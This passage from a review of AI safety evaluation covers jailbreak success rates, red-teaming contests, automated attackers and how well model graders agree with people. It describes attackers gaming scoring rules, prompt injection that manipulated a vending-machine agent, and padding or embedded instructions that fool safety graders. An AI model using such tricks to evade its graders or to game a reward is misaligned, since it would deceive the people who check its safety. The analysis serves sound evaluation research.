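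Comparisons between two automated methods can be just as misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent undisguised harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 and sampled 50 answers to each, with a setting that increased randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated methods on the same requests, though it used a different grader.

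The requests may not be harmful, either. That set of 160 included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, and an attacker that gets an answer to it hasn't found a weakness. The grader can also make more mistakes on one attacker's results than on another's, which would create a difference in success rates even if the two attackers were equally good.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't think every red-teaming exercise needs to measure an attack success rate. Sometimes a single example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. If one person finds a way to make a model delete a user's files, the developer should fix it even if 10,000 other attempts didn't work.

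### A few people find the best attacks

Averages also obscure large differences between contestants. In the Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. One participant wrote all 63 versions of an attack that, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A lab may therefore learn less from thousands of successful attacks on weak models than from a handful on a strong one.

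The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, was a partner in the research and helped to analyse the contest, so it isn't a neutral judge of the contest's value. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests because determined attackers keep inventing new methods, while many models already resist the known ones. People found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. A fixed question set clearly couldn't have supplied these new attacks. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red might have, but CAISI did not compare the contest with one.

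Contests are also cheap. Gray Swan's $40,000 in prizes produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 per attack, excluding the cost of running the models and the website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger contest that collected 1.8 million attacks in a month on agents built from 22 models. More than 60,000 of those attacks succeeded.

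These numbers weaken the argument that too few people are available to write prompt injections. They also show that people can produce far more attacks than a lab's own red team could. But a month-long contest is too slow to supply GPT-Red's kind of training, in which the target keeps changing.

### Attackers that game the score or refuse to attack

An automated attacker learns to do whatever its scoring rule rewards, which may not be what the researchers want. Nasr and colleagues trained a model to make a target produce a particular phrase, and scored it by how likely the target was to write that phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the same text many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. The higher score showed almost nothing about the defence.

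OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit badly written rules. In one training exercise, the defender had instructions never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call such tricks common. In their jailbreaking exercises, they also had to reject attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked the defender to translate it, since a translation gives the attacker nothing new.

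Human red-teamers also look for loopholes in the scoring rules, especially when there are prizes. But an automated attacker can repeat the same loophole thousands of times before anyone notices. If a lab then trains its next model on the results, the model learns to avoid something harmless. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the successful attacks and decide whether they are real. This takes much less time than writing the attacks, but it requires a person who understands both the rule and its purpose.

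Refusals cause the opposite error, making the target look safer than it is, if the software counts them as failed attacks. Most public models have learned to decline harmful requests, and a model used as an attacker may also decline to write them for a test. Suppose an attacker is given 100 dangerous biology questions, refuses to work on 40 and succeeds on 15 of the remaining 60. Its success rate is 25% on the questions it tried, but the software reports 15%.

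A lab can avoid this problem by using a model that it hasn't trained to refuse. Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model of this kind as the attacker in several early experiments. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red because criminals could use it. Third-party evaluators who rely on public models may therefore have weaker attackers than the labs they are checking, particularly on the most dangerous subjects. Automation may help these evaluators least on those subjects, where they need it most because human experts are hard to find.

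### Where automated attackers now do better

A trained automated attacker now does better than most people when the target and goal are already set and software can check the result. It doesn't get bored, it adapts to each model, and a lab can rerun it under the same conditions. OpenAI reran its attacker against every main release from GPT-5.3 onwards and could track how quickly its models were becoming harder to attack. A series of human contests would give a much rougher comparison, because different people enter each time and returning entrants learn from earlier rounds.

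GPT-Red can also use what it learns in simulation to attack a real system. OpenAI tested this on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, it did no better than an untrained GPT-5.5 on the easy ones but kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. Neither test included human attackers, so the results show that GPT-Red is capable but not that it is better than an expert.

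The evidence is strongest for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, attacks that build up over a long conversation, and attempts to get forbidden information. Checking such information may also take a domain expert.

People are still better than automated attackers at deciding what to attack. A red-teamer might notice, for example, that a model has begun to imitate the user's voice, a new problem that no existing scoring rule covered. Once people have described such a problem, an automated attacker can search for other cases far more thoroughly than they could. Labs therefore need fewer people to write variations on known attacks, but they still need people who can recognise failures they weren't told to look for.

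## How well model graders agree with people on harmful answers

Software can check whether a prompt injection made a model leak a file, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires reading it. Researchers and labs now give much of that reading to model graders. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) attributes the change to the fact that people judge answers well but are expensive and can't read enough of them. One of the studies below graded 60,000 answers, which would take one person about six months of full-time work at a minute per answer.

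A careful reader without specialist training can recognise most of those harmful answers, such as threats, insults or instructions for fraud, so a shortage of skilled evaluators explains little of this automation. It is less clear whether model graders agree with people about which answers are harmful.

### How a grader produces a score

A grader consists of a model and a prompt, and changing either can change the verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) therefore treats each pairing as a separate grader and tests 37 models with five types of prompt.

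*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) used a typical design to test whether persuasion could get open models to answer harmful requests in Indian languages. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the tested model's usage policy, the user's request and the model's answer. It compared the answer with the policy and gave it a score from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. The policies came from different companies, so the same answer could break one model's rules and not another's, but merging the policies into one gave similar results.

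In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead gave their graders 20 safety principles, such as child safety and financial fraud, and defined each score from 1 to 5 for every principle. Each grader returns a score and a reason of at most 20 words for each principle, in a fixed format that a program can read.

They also scored the models' written reasoning separately from the final answers, because a grader given only the answers would miss unsafe reasoning behind a safe-looking answer. With DeepMath-Zero-7B, a small open model, about 3% of responses combined seriously unsafe reasoning with an answer that looked safe.

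To validate a grader, researchers have people label a sample of the same answers and then compare the two sets of labels one answer at a time, because similar totals don't show that people and the grader flagged the same answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, which the paper describes as closely consistent. With those totals, people and GPT-4o could have agreed on as few as 14 of the 300 answers (5%), if they flagged entirely different ones, or as many as 95%, if their choices overlapped as much as possible. In the same paper, two graders scored 3,150 other answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 called 478 of them unsafe, and GPT-4o called 417 unsafe.

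### Studies in which graders match people

Li, Hou and colleagues compared two graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three people on 80 samples, and found that the graders agreed with people slightly more than the people agreed with one another. Kappa was 0.74 between graders and people and 0.68 among people on whether a final answer seriously violated each principle. On the models' reasoning, the figures were 0.71 and 0.62.

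The test is small. Its 80 samples included both answers and reasoning, so each pair of figures is based on fewer than 80. Scoring each sample on 20 principles produced 1,600 scores, but many were easy to assign. For example, a question about poisons clearly doesn't violate copyright. Agreement on such easy cases raises kappa as well as raw agreement.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) has the most human-labelled answers of these studies. GPT-4o sorted 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of them. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.64, close to the 0.67 between the annotators themselves. Agreement was highest on harmful instructions, at 0.71, and lowest on deliberately tricky prompts, at 0.56. By language, it ranged from 0.57 for Nepali to 0.69 for Hindi.

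Some of the disagreement probably came from the instructions. GPT-4o's prompt defined "safe" to include an appropriate refusal, even though "refusal" was a separate label. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o labeled an answer that discouraged arson "safe" and an answer that declined to teach shoplifting "refusal". The annotators' guidelines also included a rule, missing from GPT-4o's prompt, to choose "unsafe" when an answer seemed 60/40 unsafe. Clearer instructions might have raised the kappa without a better grader.

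Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with requests in English and Hausa about subjects such as West African fraud schemes and homemade guns. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and two safety experts checked 270 of them. The grader matched the experts on 234 (87%) and missed 26 harmful answers. The paper reports this as a rate of 9.6%, or one violation in ten, but that is a percentage of all 270 answers, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that the experts called about 195 answers harmful, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful ones. The grader's average reported confidence was 0.99, so its confidence scores would have been little help in finding its mistakes.

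Mondal and colleagues found the highest agreement. Native speakers labelled 100 answers in each language, and the grader's kappa with them was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. But this check counted a score of 3 or more as unsafe, while the attack success rate counted only 4 and 5. The kappas therefore don't measure how well the grader agrees with people about which answers deserve at least a 4, which is the judgment the published success rates depend on.

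| Study | Grader | Answers labelled by people | Kappa, grader and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Hou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 80, including reasoning | 0.74 on final answers | 0.68 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Said and Sani | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 270 | About 0.69, calculated from their counts | 0.69 |
| Mondal and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 per language | 0.81 to 0.84 | – |

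These results suggest that a general-purpose model can stand in for an ordinary reader when grading most answers. However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study led from the Technical University of Munich. It argues that developers validate graders on ordinary answers and then use them on answers produced by attacks, which can look quite different.

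They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and put them to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used five attack settings:

- asking directly, many times
- adding a string of characters found by automated search
- running the same kind of search with a grader's score to guide it
- making random changes to the spelling and trying again, up to 10,000 times per request (called best-of-N)
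- having another model rewrite the request after each failure

A grader called StrongREJECT then checked every answer, and people labelled 6,642 of the answers it had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired contractors for the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the contractors' assignments and agreed with 95% of the contractors' decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

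The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that the number of answers fell as the harm score rose. If so, people found no harm in nearly four in five of the answers that StrongREJECT had counted as successful attacks.

The researchers next tested four other graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. They used a subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier was right on only 45% of Llama's answers to direct requests. Changing the score at which a grader called an answer harmful didn't help much, because the scores barely separated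 harmful answers from harmless ones.

Combining the graders didn't solve the problem either. On some requests, the four agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When three graders had all misjudged an answer, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%, far below chance. The graders seem to share many of the same mistakes, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence of a correct judgment than it appears.

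The title overstates how far these results apply. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out all the refusals it had correctly recognised. StrongREJECT had misjudged every harmless answer that remained, and similar graders were likely to make the same mistakes. The selection also means the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

The other four graders were all specialised classifiers, and HarmBench's was built on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o might have done much better on the same answers. The researchers also left out commercial models as targets, partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests.

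Newer specialised graders still have problems. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, used two recent ones, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The attack success rates measured with the two graders differed by about 30% for each of two target models, so at least one grader must have been a poor guide to how people would judge the answers.

### Correcting an attack success rate

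The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* make it possible to correct an attack success rate for a grader's false alarms. The correction uses the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people also call harmful:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

Suppose an attacker tries 100 requests and the grader flags one answer each for 80 of them. The reported attack success rate per request is 80%. If the grader's precision is 22%, as StrongREJECT's was across the labelled answers, the corrected rate is 0.80 × 0.22, or about 18%.

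The correction can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest corrected rate. It tries each request so many times that even a very small grader error rate can inflate its reported success. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms, and the request will almost certainly count as a success.

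The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.78^5, or 71%. The real figure is probably lower, since a grader that wrongly flags one answer to a request is likely to wrongly flag similar ones.

Precision accounts for false alarms but not for missed harms. A fuller correction also divides by recall, the share of harmful answers that the grader catches:

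corrected rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Correcting for a grader's errors can raise a success rate as well as lower it. Said and Sani reported that 64.8% of answers were unsafe. Their grader's precision was 94.4%, and the counts imply a recall of about 87%. The corrected rate is 0.648 × 0.944 / 0.867, or about 71%, so the models were probably less safe than the grader's score suggested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't correct for recall, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed.

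A lab can't reuse a precision figure from another test, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are. The table shows results for a hypothetical grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, on three sets of 1,000 answers.

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
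| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |

As models become safer, a growing share of a grader's alarms will be false, even if the grader stays just as good. For example, OpenAI's grader marked only one of the human attacks replayed on GPT-5.6 as successful, and that was a false alarm.

A lab with a safe model has few flagged answers to check. A person could read all 59 in the last row in an hour or two. Finding the one harmful answer that the grader missed would be much harder, because it is among the 941 unflagged answers.

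### Style and padding

A model grader can also change its verdict when an answer's wording changes but its harmfulness doesn't. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels almost always matched.

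Formatting answers as bulleted lists made the four tested graders slightly more accurate, but three of them missed more harmful answers when the answers read like stories. HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of 50 harmful answers (12%) in their original form and 18 of 50 (36%) as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, though it wrongly flagged a few more harmless answers. With only 50 harmful answers, one more mistake moves the miss rate by two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little, but HarmBench's 12 extra misses are harder to dismiss.

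Eiras and colleagues then tried to fool the graders by adding harmless text before and after each answer, leaving the harmful part in place. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original answers, missed all 50 harmful answers when they were padded this way. HarmBench's classifier handled this padding, but its miss rate reached 94% when the researchers added a very long harmless passage at the end.

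An outside attacker usually can't edit a model's answer before the grader reads it, but can ask the model to begin and end with something innocent. A company evading a safety check could train its model to do the same. Eiras and colleagues expected such attacks to work on at least some models, though they didn't test this step.

These tricks can also work on larger or more general models. Eiras and colleagues tested a recent general-purpose grader with 8 billion parameters, and a simple instruction in the answer telling the grader to call it safe worked better on that model than on the specialised ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. This is especially worrying for safety tests, because models often apologise before they refuse but can also apologise and then comply.

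### Leniency toward related models

Labs sometimes use their own models as graders, as OpenAI did when an older model checked GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. If graders are biased toward related models, a lab's scores will look better than they should.

Said and Sani found some evidence of this. They had GPT-4o regrade 150 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. Both graders rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers safe, but the Gemini grader rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Said and Sani call this "kinship bias" and suggest that the Gemini grader tended to classify ambiguous answers from a related model as refusals.

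The evidence for family bias is weak. If the 150 answers were divided equally among the three models, the difference is only four answers out of 50. Graders can also differ in strictness for reasons unrelated to family, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o did on answers from a Llama model. A general difference in strictness would probably have appeared in the grading of Claude's answers too, which makes family bias more plausible. But settling the question would take a larger study that compares both graders with people separately for each model.

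Li, Hou and colleagues reduced the risk of favouritism by averaging the scores of a Claude grader and a Gemini grader. A lab could do the same with a competitor's model, or ask an outside evaluator to choose the grader. Either step would help with favouritism, but not with mistakes that graders from different companies share.

### Why average agreement can hide failure under attack

The same grader can have a kappa of 0.64 on ordinary answers and perform almost randomly on attacked ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 900 are plain refusals that the grader correctly calls safe. People call 50 of the other 100 harmful. The grader flags 35 of those 50, but it also flags 31 of the 50 harmless ones. It is right on 54 of the 100 difficult answers, which is barely better than chance.

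Across all 1,000 answers, however, the grader is right on 954, or 95%, and its kappa is about 0.58. A paper could honestly report either result. The average would be useful for measuring how often a model refuses, but it would badly mislead someone counting successful attacks, because 31 of the 66 answers the grader flags would be false alarms.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar difference with real graders. On 720 answers to attacks, Llama Guard 3 agreed with HarmBench's grader on 84% and with GPT-4o on 88%. The researchers then chose 240 answers for people to label, including many on which the graders disagreed. Among the 132 that people considered clear, GPT-4o was right on 78%, Llama Guard on 77% and HarmBench's grader on 67%. These figures understate the graders' usual accuracy, because whenever two graders disagree about a clear case, one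 of them must be wrong. They are a better guide to how much a grader helps with hard cases.

Attackers make hard cases more common. A program that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever the grader marks as a success will collect the grader's mistakes along with the real successes, even without any information about how the grader works. If the program also uses the grader's score to choose its next attempt, it can move steadily towards answers that the grader misjudges, much as OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit badly written rules.

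*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this. As the attacks continued, people didn't rate the resulting answers as consistently more harmful. The researchers suggest this is partly because they selected flagged answers, which probably included fewer refusals than the full set, so even the early ones were relatively harmful. The longer searches may still have produced more harmful answers overall by getting past more refusals.

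Attempts to make a model safer can go wrong in a similar way. Li, Hou and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to steer it away from harmful responses. On 20 test prompts, the most aggressive setting appeared to cut unsafe responses from 80% to 15%, while the setting they chose cut them only to 40%. When they read the responses, they found that the most aggressive setting had made the model repetitive or incoherent. The grader's "safe" ratings were partly justified, since nobody could use that text to cause harm, but a lab that looked only at the scores would have chosen the setting that broke the model.

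None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 as graders. Those models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, and padding may not fool them as easily. But attackers have improved too, so a lab would need to test the grader on answers from its current attackers, even if the grader had a high kappa on last year's answers.

### When people disagree

All of these tests treat people's labels as the standard, but people often disagree. Kappa between human raters ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 in the studies by Li, Hou and colleagues, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, Said and Sani, and Park and colleagues. Two members of Park's team independently labelled the 240 difficult answers as safe, ambiguous or harmful, then settled their 47 disagreements. The most common label was ambiguous, which they gave to 108 answers.

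A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are at recognising harm. Suppose two people each give the correct yes-or-no label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 81% of answers and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time, but a flawed grader could do the same if it had learned the mistakes people tend to share. We would expect a good grader to produce the result that Li, Hou and colleagues found, but that result doesn't prove that the grader is right where people are wrong.

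Taking the majority view of several raters removes many careless mistakes, but it doesn't settle disagreements about what "harmful" means. If a model gives partial instructions for a crime, with warnings, *A Coin Flip for Safety* would count the answer as harmful, because its scale for human raters treats partial compliance as a failure. Mondal and colleagues would probably give the same answer a 3, which is too low to count as a successful attack. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's rubric also counts factually incorrect answers as unsafe, while the raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could label an answer harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

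A lab has to choose among these definitions even if it has a better grader or a larger panel. It can then reduce disagreement by giving people and the grader the same instructions, including a rule for doubtful cases. It can also report ambiguous answers separately, so readers can see how much the success rate depends on them.

Checking a grader takes much less human time than replacing it. At two minutes per answer, two experts would each need nine hours to grade Said and Sani's 270 answers, whereas one person would need 48 hours to grade all 1,440. But the lab has to repeat the check when the model, the attack or the grader changes, and it needs people with the right knowledge. Said and Sani's test focused on local fraud and violence, and they report that the 26 harmful answers their grader missed contained subtle harms that the experts recognised. On technical subjects, a grader could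 agree with ordinary readers on every answer even if they were all wrong.

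## Grading that needs a specialist

On technical subjects, a model grader depends on knowledge that experts have already put into the test. Physicians can write rubrics that list what a good answer should contain, biologists mostly write questions with fixed answers, and programmers write software that runs a model's code and checks the result. Experts then don't have to read every new answer, but these methods can miss mistakes that nobody foresaw.

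### Medical answers and physicians' rubrics

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests how well models respond in conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. One criterion might be that the response tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A model then marks each criterion "met" or "not met" for every new response.

OpenAI compared its grader with physicians who had marked the same responses, and reported a macro F1 of about 0.71. An F1 score combines precision and recall, the measures used above to correct attack success rates, into one figure for each label:

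F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well just by choosing the more common label. The table compares two hypothetical graders on 100 criteria, 77 of which physicians marked as met.

| Grader | Agrees when physicians say "met" | Agrees when physicians say "not met" | Raw agreement | Macro F1 |
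|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 77 of 77 | 0 of 23 | 77% | 0.44 |
| Reads the response | 64 of 77 | 14 of 23 | 78% | 0.71 |

The two graders have almost the same raw agreement with physicians, but only the second can detect when a response falls short. Its grades still differ from the physicians' on 22 of the 100 criteria.

Physicians often disagree with each other too. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, reports an agreement score of 0.728 between physicians on 52 of the original cases, compared with 0.667 to 0.674 between model graders and those physicians. On the Japanese version, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, for a kappa of 0.51, which is lower than the 0.62 to 0.70 between people who labelled harmful answers in the studies above. A second physician would therefore probably have agreed with the grader on some of its apparent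 errors.

Graders also differ in strictness. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders on 6,853 HealthBench criteria that physicians had already marked. Physicians marked 77% as met. GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the largest open models marked more criteria as met than the physicians did. A consistently strict grader can still rank models fairly, but it is a poor choice for tests with a fixed pass threshold, which include many of the labs' safety tests.

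In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians each graded 5,750 Chinese medical answers. GPT-5.1's agreement with their grades averaged a macro F1 of 0.76, slightly below the 0.78 of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. The researchers' own grader reached 0.83. All three automated graders agreed more closely with the first group, mostly residents (doctors still in training), than with the more senior second group. The automated graders may be better at applying textbook standards than at matching experienced judgment, or the senior physicians may have been less consistent.

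Another Chinese benchmark, *MedRealMM* (2026), produced more reassuring results. Three graders from different companies gave average scores within 3% of each other on 1,797 criteria, and agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with each other. However, all the responses came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test shows little about whether the graders would treat different models equally.

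How closely AI graders agree with people also depends on what they are grading. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes earlier research in which graders closely matched people on summaries of clinical notes, a fairly narrow task. In a study of real cases, however, AI evaluators' ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians. In another comparison, even the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the graders into a jury helped only a little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, because a grader that can assess whether an answer is complete may be unable to assess whether the treatment is safe.

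### What a rubric saves and what it misses

Writing a good rubric takes a lot of expert time. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce 101 research questions and 2,593 grading criteria, or about 28 hours per question. If an expert needed half an hour to grade an answer directly, the rubric would save time only after about 55 answers to the same question. A lab that tests many versions of a model during training can reach that number quickly. An outside evaluator who tests one model before release would do better to grade the answers directly.

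Rubrics therefore suit a lab with many tests to grade better than a lab that is short of experts right now. Sharma and colleagues also kept their costs down by using people with strong technical backgrounds who weren't specialists in each subject. A rubric for virology would need writers who are harder to find and more expensive.

A rubric can cover likely mistakes, but an expert who reads the answer can also spot unlikely ones. This matters most when the danger is hard to see. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested conversations about self-harm in which the user's intent typically isn't clear from any single message but can be clear from the whole conversation. A clinician might notice that someone who was desperate an hour ago has become strangely calm. A grader that checks only for a crisis number could pass a response that ignored the change.

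OpenAI mainly measures whether the model's responses in its difficult safety conversations break company policy. A response to a suicidal person can comply with every policy and still be cold, badly timed or too quick to end the conversation. A grader that agrees with physicians about drug doses may not agree with psychiatrists about such a response, so a lab would have to test the grader on mental-health conversations.

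Automated scoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to medicine. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores in September 2026, 19 days after publishing the model's system card, because it had misconfigured the original run.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

In biology, models now outscore the experts they are measured against. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, and the model beat every expert on all four question sets, except for one person who had answered only two questions on one set. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the result two months later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it scored 68% on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models also match or beat experts on longer computer tasks, such as designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot.

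These scores don't show whether a model could help someone without training to make a virus. An uplift trial tests that more directly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

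Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

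| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The results are consistent both with models reducing the success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

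Models helped in smaller ways. The group with models learned to grow cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because cell handling is easier to learn from video than from text.

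The question sets had suggested a much larger effect. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the forecasters also overestimated how well people would do with only the internet, so part of their error came from underestimating how hard the work was. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

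### Why the novices failed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the novices' lack of manual skill, which no question set measures, was only part of the problem. The researchers, who work at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

Before assembling DNA, participants had to work out which pieces to use, a task that requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original count implied.

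This suggests that many people failed before their manual skill mattered, often after a model had given them bad advice. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have reached 41% with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and that the older models handled poorly written questions badly. SecureBio wrote the virology question set and sells evaluations, so it has an interest in showing that computer tests can be informative.

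A better automated test might have predicted some of these failures. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks using precise technical language. A novice may leave out an essential detail when asking a question and not know that the answer is wrong. A test could give the model real questions from novices and check its advice against a known answer, without any laboratory work.

Models have helped novices a great deal on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The exception was a set of long virology tasks, on which novices with models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58.

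### Trials with newer models

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still cites Active Site's mid-2025 trial as evidence on laboratory work. In the newer trials in Anthropic's system cards, participants write plans and protocols that experts grade, so these trials test knowledge and judgment but not manual skill.

In one of these trials, participants used Claude Mythos Preview to write a protocol for recovering a virus. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. The same model scored 57% on SecureBio's virology questions, compared with 22% for the experts, yet no participant produced a complete protocol.

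A co-author of the Active Site trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the main barrier to running more of these trials is "talent—especially excellent ops—not cost". The trial cost $1.9 million, while two well-known biology question sets cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial occupied four people for more than a year, and they had to complete ethics approval, recruitment and pilot tests before it could start.

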